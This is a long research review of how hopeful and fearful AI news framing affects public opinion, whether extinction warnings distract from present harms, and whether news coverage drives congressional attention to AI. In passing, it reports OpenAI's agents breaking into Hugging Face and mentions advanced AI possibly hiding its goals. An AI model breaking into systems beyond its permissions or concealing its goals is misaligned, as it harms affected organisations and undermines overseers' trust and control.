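Readers who become more worried about AI may still not act on it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured opinions and willingness to act among 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation, while others read no statement. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

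In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

Participants' choices of specific policies didn't follow the same pattern. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, with weaker evidence that they also raised support for education policies and constraints on big technology companies. The optimistic and balanced statements also raised support for innovation tax credits by more than 3 points. Readers of the optimistic and pessimistic statements disagreed most clearly over taxing companies that use robots. A poll that asked only whether politicians should intervene would not have shown most of these effects.

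The researchers then offered participants a choice of three petitions. About 45 percent of the control group said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered that share by about 3 percentage points. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on it, even though it made people want government action. Only about 3 percent of all participants went on to sign a petition on Change.org, so saying yes in a survey is a poor predictor of what people will do.

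Battiston and colleagues also found that the statements tended to weaken people's earlier views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. If news has the same effect, exposure to both hype and doom could bring readers' views closer together.

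### Messages designed to mobilize people

Campaigners want to know which warning is most likely to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18), which let the researchers rank all 18 messages without asking anyone to sort the whole list.

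Of the six frames, jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. It finished last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and have trouble relating to a danger outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either explanation applies to AI.

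The ranking can't show how strongly any message affects people, because the six themes would still be ranked from first to last if all of them were persuasive or none were. There was also no control group, and participants were guessing what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is reason to doubt that the most popular theme would produce the most political action.

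The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write as advocates who want the public to demand policies against AI risks, including extinction. They hope concern about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits, and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe.

A message can mobilize people without informing them. For example, a message about children could bring in thousands of signatures without explaining how a chatbot failed or what a safeguard would cost. The ranking also isn't evidence of which danger is greatest, since people can find a real danger uncompelling.

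Making a threat to jobs seem closer may not make it more alarming either. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang. Participants read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or saw no date. Those told the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away.

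### Extinction warnings and specific policies in 2026

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either an extinction warning or an argument for a specific AI safeguard, then asked both groups which rules they want. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi instead ran experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms.

The closest evidence from 2026 comes from focus groups that Engagious held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women, reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

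Participants in that first round supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies Engagious recommends include government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. In these groups, at least, people don't seem to have needed to fear extinction to support safeguards.

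For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. The company says many were horrified and no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible. A real failure may therefore persuade people who distrust a famous person's prediction. But the company also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people dumber, and didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the break-in account may not be the only reason reactions differed.

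*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after they attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI was 70 percent. Although attendees answered the same questions twice, the survey cannot isolate the event's effect on their views without random assignment and a comparison group that heard a different talk. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are also unlikely to resemble the general public.

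### Why news may work differently outside experiments

Most of the experiments tested positive or negative texts rather than hype or doom. Of the randomized experiments on hopeful and fearful texts, only the one by Bingaman and colleagues mentioned the end of humanity, in a single sentence. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans watched videos with different levels of hype and either good or bad outcomes. This design separates exaggeration from tone, but the study measured the credibility of scientists and journalists, not opinions about AI policy.

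Experiments also make people pay more attention than they usually would. Battiston and colleagues didn't let participants continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. Suppose an article shifts its readers' views by 5 points, but only one in ten people who see the headline reads the article. If the headline alone has no effect, the average shift among everyone who saw the headline is half a point.

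Some participants are inattentive, which could make measured effects too small. Silva Luna and colleagues planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every item in more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of their participants, so they relaxed the rule. Identical answers can be sincere, but this many suggest that some people weren't reading the questions carefully.

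None of these experiments tested repeated exposure, so they could also understate the influence of news. Someone who reads a frightening article every week for a year may change their views more than someone who reads one, or may get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

Most studies measured opinions within minutes of showing people a news frame. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy. The smaller sample could have missed a weak effect, and the US presidential election and the collapse of Germany's government in between may also have affected people's answers. A frame's effect may fade unless news outlets keep repeating it.

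Outside experiments, people also hear competing messages and remember earlier ones. Nearly all the randomized experiments took place before extinction warnings became major news in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says people outside the AI companies increasingly hear these warnings as a safety alarm instead of a thought experiment. Someone who has heard them many times might react less to another article, or might find it more believable than a reader did in 2020.

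The most important limit for policy is that general questions about regulation don't show which rules people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree that "AI requires regulation." Someone who wants a license for every powerful model and someone who wants only labels on deepfakes could both choose 7. If a frightening article raises the average from 5.0 to 5.2, legislators still can't tell which rules gained support.

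More specific questions give more useful answers, but the answers depend on the choices offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose an outright ban. With a different alternative, only 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful AI. A framing experiment with paired choices like these could show whether hopeful and fearful news changes which rules people prefer, as well as how much they say they want regulation.

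## Does talk of human extinction distract the public from present harms?

Talk of human extinction probably doesn't make people take AI's present harms less seriously. In three large experiments, headlines about an AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but didn't consistently lower their ratings of problems such as bias, misinformation and job loss. It is less clear whether talk of extinction diverts money or legislators' time from those problems. Several foundations have pledged more money for work on present harms since 2023, but they might have pledged even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

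### Three claims in one

The distraction hypothesis spread in mid-2023, after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarize the editorial's two main complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

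In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender accuse AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They say existing systems already contribute to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

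Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. Her complaint is about people who play down present harms. Someone could accept it and still think a warning about extinction does no damage if it doesn't play down those harms.

AI companies have used the distraction argument too. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was skeptical of futuristic predictions. His position counts against the theory that extinction talk suits the industry, since he wanted less of it.

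Critics still made this claim in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) says that stories of a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral but steers attention toward "imagined catastrophes".

These writers treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Talk of extinction might make the public less concerned about present harms, move money away from people who work on them, or take up time that legislators and regulators would have spent on them. Any of these could happen without the others. Voters might stay just as angry about biased lending software while a senator with time for one AI hearing devotes it to superintelligence. The open letter described in Data & Society's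 *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) concerned only a government agency. Its signatories asked NIST, the US standards institute, not to let newer concerns overshadow well-known harms.

### The Zurich experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction reduces public concern about present harms. They preregistered three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. They recruited different people for each experiment: 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3).

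Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on a single topic, either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then judged statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this "capability" question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so Study 2 asked separately about an outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it occurred. Study 3 used all three measures.

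The table shows how far the existential-risk headlines moved people's answers. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so even if none of the effects existed, three or four results would be significant by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The adjusted p-value corrects for this.

| What people judged | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
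| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
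| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, its effects on their ratings of immediate risks should be negative. Six of the seven effects are positive, though only the one from Study 1 is still significant after correction. The negative effect came from Study 2, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the significance threshold, and Study 3 did not reproduce the drop.

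Participants in Study 3 also thought immediate risks considerably more likely than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't change that order. They rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. If they had human extinction in mind, this suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't capture how much worse extinction would be than, for example, misinformation.

### What the null result rules out

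A nonsignificant result can hide a real effect, but the range of effects that fit the data shows how large that effect could be. In Study 3, the effect on the perceived impact of immediate risks was 0.11, with a p-value of 0.45. An estimate with that p-value lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero (the standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance from sample to sample). It follows that:

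standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

A fall of half a point on the ten-point scale is very unlikely, but a fall of a tenth of a point would fit the results.

Study 2 deserves more weight than the article's title suggests. Its p-value implies a standard error of no more than about 0.15, so its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.71 to −0.13. The two studies' estimates differ by 0.53 points, which is more than chance usually produces. Averaging them equally gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.05. But singling out the one discouraging result from a long list exaggerates its importance. In the same study, the same headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely.

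The two studies also differed in ways that might explain the gap. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants in Study 3 rated every statement. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

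Like the other framing experiments, these measured people's views after a single exposure, not after months of similar news. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group shows the effect of adding extinction news to what people already know. The comparison can't show how readers are affected by losing other coverage, such as when an editor drops an investigation of facial recognition to run a column on superintelligence.

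Someone can rate both extinction and present harms 8 out of 10 and still put extinction first when choosing a candidate or a cause, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean a high priority. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and sign a petition, but they based their published test of the hypothesis on the ratings.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of the extinction warnings, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about distraction. He had co-written *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which argued that industry leaders who really thought their next systems might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once. He had changed his mind about distraction more than a year before the study appeared, so the experiments weren't what persuaded him. He also thought that the coalitions that influence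 policy hadn't been distracted, and that campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

### Limited worry and limited attention

Institutions have limits that survey respondents don't face. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics can't study every risk at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate can settle on one subject. They argue that making extinction a global priority would necessarily divert attention and resources from problems such as privacy, cybersecurity and AI's effects on workers.

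Talk of human extinction does not necessarily take attention away from the present harms of AI. A legislature that holds an extra hearing on extinction might take the time from farm subsidies instead of from AI bias. Interest in extinction might also lead it to spend more time on AI in general.

Psychologists have tested a related idea, the finite pool of worry, which holds that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) compared it with the idea that attention is limited. They used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment, tracking people's reported worries and attention in the US, Italy and China, along with news and Twitter. As attention to the pandemic and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry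 about it did not. Researchers who surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 also found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen.

Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* reports the opposite conclusion. As the pandemic worsened, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. The drop in tweets fits the theory that attention is limited. The calmer tone is better evidence that people worried less, but those who kept tweeting about the climate during the pandemic may differ from those who stopped.

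If people respond to AI risks as they responded to climate change in these studies, supporters and critics of the distraction hypothesis may both be partly right. Participants in the Zurich experiments kept rating present harms as serious, and those ratings resemble a measure of worry. People who call extinction talk a distraction mostly complain about hearings, headlines and grants, which depend on attention.

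The comparison with the pandemic and climate change is loose, though. COVID-19 closed schools and filled hospitals, while existential risk appeared in under 3 percent of the AI articles in the largest count, which ended in October 2024. The pandemic and climate change are also separate subjects, whereas an article about AI destroying humanity may remind readers of AI's other problems.

### Searches, followers and grants

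In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs of distraction in what people searched for, whom they followed and what foundations funded. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his analysis to argue that attention to present harms didn't fall.

Grunewald's most ambitious test used Google searches from January 2022 onward. Interest in existential risk and in present harms could both rise because AI was becoming famous, so Grunewald used a causal model to separate that effect from any effect of existential risk on present harms. The model assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk, and that both affect interest in a present harm, or in a person or organization that campaigns on it. It also assumes that the other influences on each of these are unrelated.

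Searches about existential risk had no clear effect on ten of the 14 search topics. A one-standard-deviation increase in them seemed to raise searches for Emily Bender by 0.4 standard deviations and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, and to lower searches for copyright by 0.3 (95 percent interval −0.44 to −0.10). Grunewald treats copyright as the one possible exception to the finding of no distraction, but the effect on searches for "AI ethics" was also negative (−0.24 to −0.02).

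Even so, searches for copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the wave of extinction warnings than before it, and searches for AI ethics were 1.0 higher. If the model is right, searches for both would have risen further without the warnings.

The assumption that other influences are unrelated is doubtful. The release of a powerful model such as GPT-4 might lead people to search for both extinction and bias more than general interest in AI would predict. The calculation would then count searches caused by the release as an effect of talk of extinction. Grunewald concedes that the causal model isn't accurate and describes the evidence as weak.

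Critics of the extinction warnings, including Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that wave. This is some evidence that the warnings didn't draw attention away from these critics. But some of the new followers may have come to see them attack the warnings rather than to learn about wage theft or wrongful arrests.

Grants are a more direct measure of resources. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

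Foundations later pledged larger sums. In October 2025, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year program covering labor, democracy, education, security and the arts. The first grants totaled a little over $18 million, less than 4 percent of the pledge. They include $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* from May 2026.

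These figures make it hard to argue that extinction talk has deprived work on present harms of money. But if funding for work on existential risk grew faster, the share going to present harms fell even as the grants got bigger. The figures also can't show what foundations would have given if the warnings had never become news.

The evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts governments is mixed. Grunewald notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and privacy, while Britain's Bletchley summit, held days later, focused more on existential risk.

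### When one worry strengthens another

In economics, two goods are substitutes if people who buy more of one want less of the other, and complements if they want more of it. The blogger Scott Alexander applies these terms to people's concerns in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*. People who become concerned about police brutality will probably also care more about police fabricating evidence, so the two are complements. He jokes that near-term and long-term AI risk are apparently the only substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

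The same research can address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Alexander's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* gives the example of making AI systems easier to understand, which could show how software makes parole decisions today and later whether an advanced AI is hiding its goals. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both kinds of danger. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly base a campaign strategy on the hope that public concern about jobs and children will lead to rules that also guard against catastrophe.

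People with compatible goals aren't necessarily allies, however. In the post where he calls the two concerns "naturally aligned", Alexander admits to belittling much of the research on present harms. Activists and researchers may be more dismissive of rival concerns than people who take online surveys, so the Zurich results may not apply to them.

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who want self-regulation dominate the debate, helps companies turn discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to turn legislation toward the future too. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

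They find little support for either. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply, they say, and technology executives were already influential. A company that spread fear to avoid regulation would also risk frightening legislators into regulating it more. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is incomplete. A legislator or an editor can run out of time for present harms without any of the four effects, so refuting them doesn't settle whether talk of extinction distracts from those harms.

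Some conflicts between preventing extinction and reducing present harms would remain even with unlimited time and money. Richards and colleagues give the example of limiting the public release of AI models, which might make sense to someone who fears a system beyond human control but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. A legislature concerned about both would still have to choose one rule. Other rules avoid this conflict. For example, Richards and colleagues expect nearly everyone to support keeping autonomous AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

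### Whether extinction deserves the attention

Calling a subject a distraction assumes that it matters less than whatever it displaces, an assumption the philosopher Huw Price disputes. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accuses *Nature*'s editors of overlooking the basic safety principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, people who want to set the danger aside carry the burden of proof, much as prosecutors do in a criminal trial, because a mistake on their side would do far more harm than a mistake on the other.

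Price uses air travel to suggest how low the acceptable risk of extinction should be. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit. With eight billion people alive, even a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths.

Richards and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, the most far-fetched catastrophe may always take priority. They point out that an asteroid could also wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because it is so unlikely.

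Price answers a similar objection by arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. That is 500,000 times the aviation figure. Such estimates may be badly wrong, but a critic who wants to treat AI like an asteroid has to show that they are wrong by a very large factor.

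Price wants regulators to deal with both kinds of risk and thinks planning for them together would waste less effort, but his principle doesn't determine how many hearings or grants extinction should get, or whether warnings about it crowd out anything else. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* proposes that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks but make sure they understand the existential threat. Brookings offered that advice "for the time being" in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

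## Does news attention lead legislators to pay attention to AI?

News outlets and legislators tend to turn to AI at about the same time, but nobody appears to have shown that news coverage leads legislators to pay attention. In the most direct test, members of Congress tweeted about AI somewhat more in weeks when the *New York Times* covered it more. That study covers 2017 to 2019, and its results could reflect influence in either direction or events that drew the attention of both groups. Legislatures have discussed AI far more since ChatGPT's release, but national and party priorities seem to have shaped much of what legislators say.

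### How researchers test which came first

Time-series studies start from weekly counts of how often the news and a legislature mention AI. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) describes a review of more than fifty years of agenda-setting research. According to the review, automated classification has helped transform the field. Software can now sort millions of messages, too many for people to read.

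A simple correlation between the two counts would be misleading. If AI becomes more important every year, articles and speeches will both increase even if no legislator reads a newspaper. Attention also has inertia, because a legislature that debated AI last week is likely to still be debating it this week. The test therefore includes the legislature's own past:

speeches this week = a + b × (speeches last week) + c × (articles last week) + error

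If c is 0.02, 50 extra articles about Warden in one week are associated with one extra speech the next week. When c is reliably above zero, past news helps predict future speeches better than past speeches alone do. Economists call this Granger causality, although it only tests prediction.

News coverage can precede legislators' attention without causing it. Suppose a Senate committee schedules a hearing on Warden, newspapers preview it a week ahead, and senators give speeches about Warden on the day of the hearing. The articles came before the speeches, but the committee's decision to hold the hearing led to both.

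### Tweets and articles from 2017 to 2019

Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. AI was a minor subject for Congress in those years. Only about one in 750 of the members' roughly 1.1 million tweets concerned AI, and fewer than half of the members who used Twitter mentioned it.

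Schiff used lists of keywords to identify the innovation, ethics and competition frames. One keyword was enough, and a message could count under several frames:

| Frame | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | *Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 90% |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 68% |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 69% |

The newspaper's shares are high partly because articles are longer than tweets, so they are more likely to include a keyword. The innovation list contains "business," "rise" and forms of "change," and nearly all long articles contain at least one of these. Schiff checked the software's labels by hand on 2,000 tweets and found that they performed well (F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.96), but didn't check its labels on the articles. Since most *Times* articles count as both innovation and ethics, the study can't cleanly separate the influence of the two kinds of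 coverage.

The ethics list also combines kinds of coverage that critics of AI news want to keep separate. It includes words about bias and accountability as well as "fear," "threat" and "humanity." Articles that call Warden a threat to humanity, report on an audit of biased lending software, or claim that Warden makes banks safer would all count as ethics coverage. Schiff's results therefore concern attention to broad subjects and don't show whether hype or doom framing influences Congress.

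### The paired comparisons

Schiff first compared two groups at a time using an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which removes the long-term trend and accounts for how one unusual week affects the next. The results show whether the two groups were unusually active in the same weeks.

When *Times* coverage rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress together sent 0.87 more tweets about AI that week. Schiff gives their usual weekly number as 6.66, which makes the increase about 13 percent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the total of 1,477 tweets over three years, which averages about 9.5 a week and would make the increase about 9 percent.

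The next table shows how much each side's output rose when the other's rose by one standard deviation:

| Subject | Extra congressional tweets | P | Extra *Times* articles | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 0.87 (13.1%) | 0.024 | 1.57 (8.5%) | 0.010 |
| Innovation | 0.41 (18.0%) | 0.012 | 1.59 (9.0%) | 0.003 |
| Ethics | 0.27 (13.6%) | 0.079 | 0.94 (6.1%) | 0.119 |
| Competition | 0.03 (3.7%) | 0.736 | 0.17 (1.2%) | 0.740 |

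The link between news attention and legislators' attention is statistically significant for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. Public tweets show the same pattern. Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen to the public and the media only when they emphasize AI's economic side.

Congress may respond to ethics coverage about as much as to innovation coverage. The p-value for ethics implies a standard error of about 0.15 tweets and a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.57 tweets, which is between a 2 percent fall and a 29 percent rise relative to the usual number of ethics tweets. The same calculation for innovation gives a rise of 4 to 32 percent, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

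These comparisons also can't show whether the news or legislators moved first, because they match articles and tweets from the same week. When Schiff used only activity from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. Influence may have taken days instead of weeks, which weekly counts can't detect. The two halves of the table also largely show the same finding. If activity at the *Times* and in Congress tends to rise in the same weeks, each will appear to predict the other, and the p-values in the two directions are similar.

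Schiff sees a clearer direction between Congress and the public. A one-standard-deviation rise in public tweets went with 22 percent more congressional tweets, while a similar rise in congressional tweets went with only 2.4 percent more public ones. But the p-values, 0.003 and 0.002, are almost identical. In a simple same-week comparison, the size of the effect is:

effect = correlation × standard deviation of the group affected

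Congress sent so few tweets about AI that its weekly count could easily double. The public sent about 31,000 a week, a number that varies much less in percentage terms. The same correlation therefore produces a much larger percentage change for Congress, even if neither side leads. Schiff's models are more complicated than this, but the gap between 22 and 2.4 percent is weak evidence that the public led.

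### The three-way model

Schiff's second method, vector autoregression, is better suited to studying the order in which groups paid attention to AI. It predicts each group's attention from the attention of all three groups in the previous two weeks. If the public and the *Times* both started paying attention to AI before Congress did, the model can estimate how much each contributed to Congress's attention.

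The public accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and the *Times* for 4 to 5 percent. Nearly all the rest came from Congress itself. The newspaper's effect was borderline, since its confidence interval included zero. Congress and the public together explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in *Times* coverage. This difference is the study's best evidence that the news leads Congress more than it follows Congress, but the lead is small and may not exist.

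The public's apparent influence is surprising, because Schiff cites earlier research on 100 policy topics that found the general public doesn't lead Congress. But the public here is people who tweet with the hashtag #AI, whom Schiff expects to be younger, more educated and more often male than Americans in general. Some may work in the industry or follow technology news closely, so their apparent influence in the model could come from outlets other than the *Times*.

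### What weekly tweets leave out

The models might miss gradual influence, the kind that matters most. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of congressional AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost zero to about half. In the *Times*, the frame's share rose from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Years of articles about bias and privacy may have gradually changed what members of Congress cared about, but the models remove long-term trends before comparing the groups, because otherwise any two rising series would look connected.

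Researchers could get better evidence of whether news coverage leads legislators to pay attention to AI by studying weeks when an unrelated event pushed AI out of the news. The event would need to occupy reporters but not legislators, as the Olympics might. If legislators then said less about AI even though the technology had not changed, the drop in coverage would be a likely reason.

Tweeting about AI also takes little effort, and a member can do it without ever working on a bill. Tweets are still a reasonable guide to what interests politicians, because research cited by Schiff shows that their priorities on Twitter resemble those in their press releases and in parliament. But more tweeting could leave less capacity for lawmaking. According to *All the Tweets Fit to Print* (2026), members of Congress are spending more of their limited resources on communication, often at the expense of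 legislative staff.

Another problem is that Schiff uses one newspaper, the *Times*, to represent the media. Political elites read it, but a representative from rural Texas may pay more attention to local papers or Fox News. If those outlets covered AI in different weeks, Schiff's estimate would understate the influence of news as a whole. The data also end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, when AI was far less prominent in the news and politics.

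### Politicians as a source of news

Politicians also have reasons to seek coverage. *All the Tweets Fit to Print* examines whether legislators who tweet get more local media attention, using about 1.5 million tweets and 1.4 million articles from May 2021 to July 2023. On AI, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that some prominent Republicans, such as Senator Josh Hawley, have gained media attention by forcefully criticizing the technology.

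Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, news about AI centered increasingly on experts and political leaders. This makes it harder to trace whether the news influences politicians or politicians influence the news. If a senator warns about Warden, a newspaper reports the warning and ten other senators respond, a time-series model may make it look as if the newspaper started the discussion. The newspaper did spread the warning, but its reporters covered the subject partly because the senator had raised it.

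Agenda-building is scholars' term for how politicians, interest groups and the media together create an agenda. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a conference paper from April 2026, applies this idea to the president and Congress, using topic modeling to find the main themes in speeches and congressional records. Such a comparison can show where the two branches emphasize different subjects, but researchers would also need to include news coverage to learn whether either branch took its subjects from the press.

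*Agencies on the parliamentary radar*, a study of public agencies rather than AI, proposes that the link between newspaper coverage and parliamentary questions depends on how positive the coverage is, whether the legislator belongs to the majority or the opposition, and whether the question is asked in committee or before the full parliament. The same may be true of AI news. An opposition member can use a story about a failed government AI system to embarrass ministers, while a member of the governing party may prefer to ignore it. An average for all legislators could therefore hide a strong effect on some of them.

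### Other routes onto the agenda

Government documents also offer evidence of what drew officials to AI. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analyzed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Schiff looked for sudden events that draw attention to a problem ("focusing events") and for statistics that officials used to show that a problem existed.

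The documents often mentioned ethics in general terms, but the overwhelming majority of the events and statistics they cited concerned the economy or competition with other countries. If news about biased or intrusive AI had been driving the federal agenda, one might expect officials to have cited such cases more often. This is only indirect evidence, since news of a wrongful arrest could influence an official who never mentions it in a strategy.

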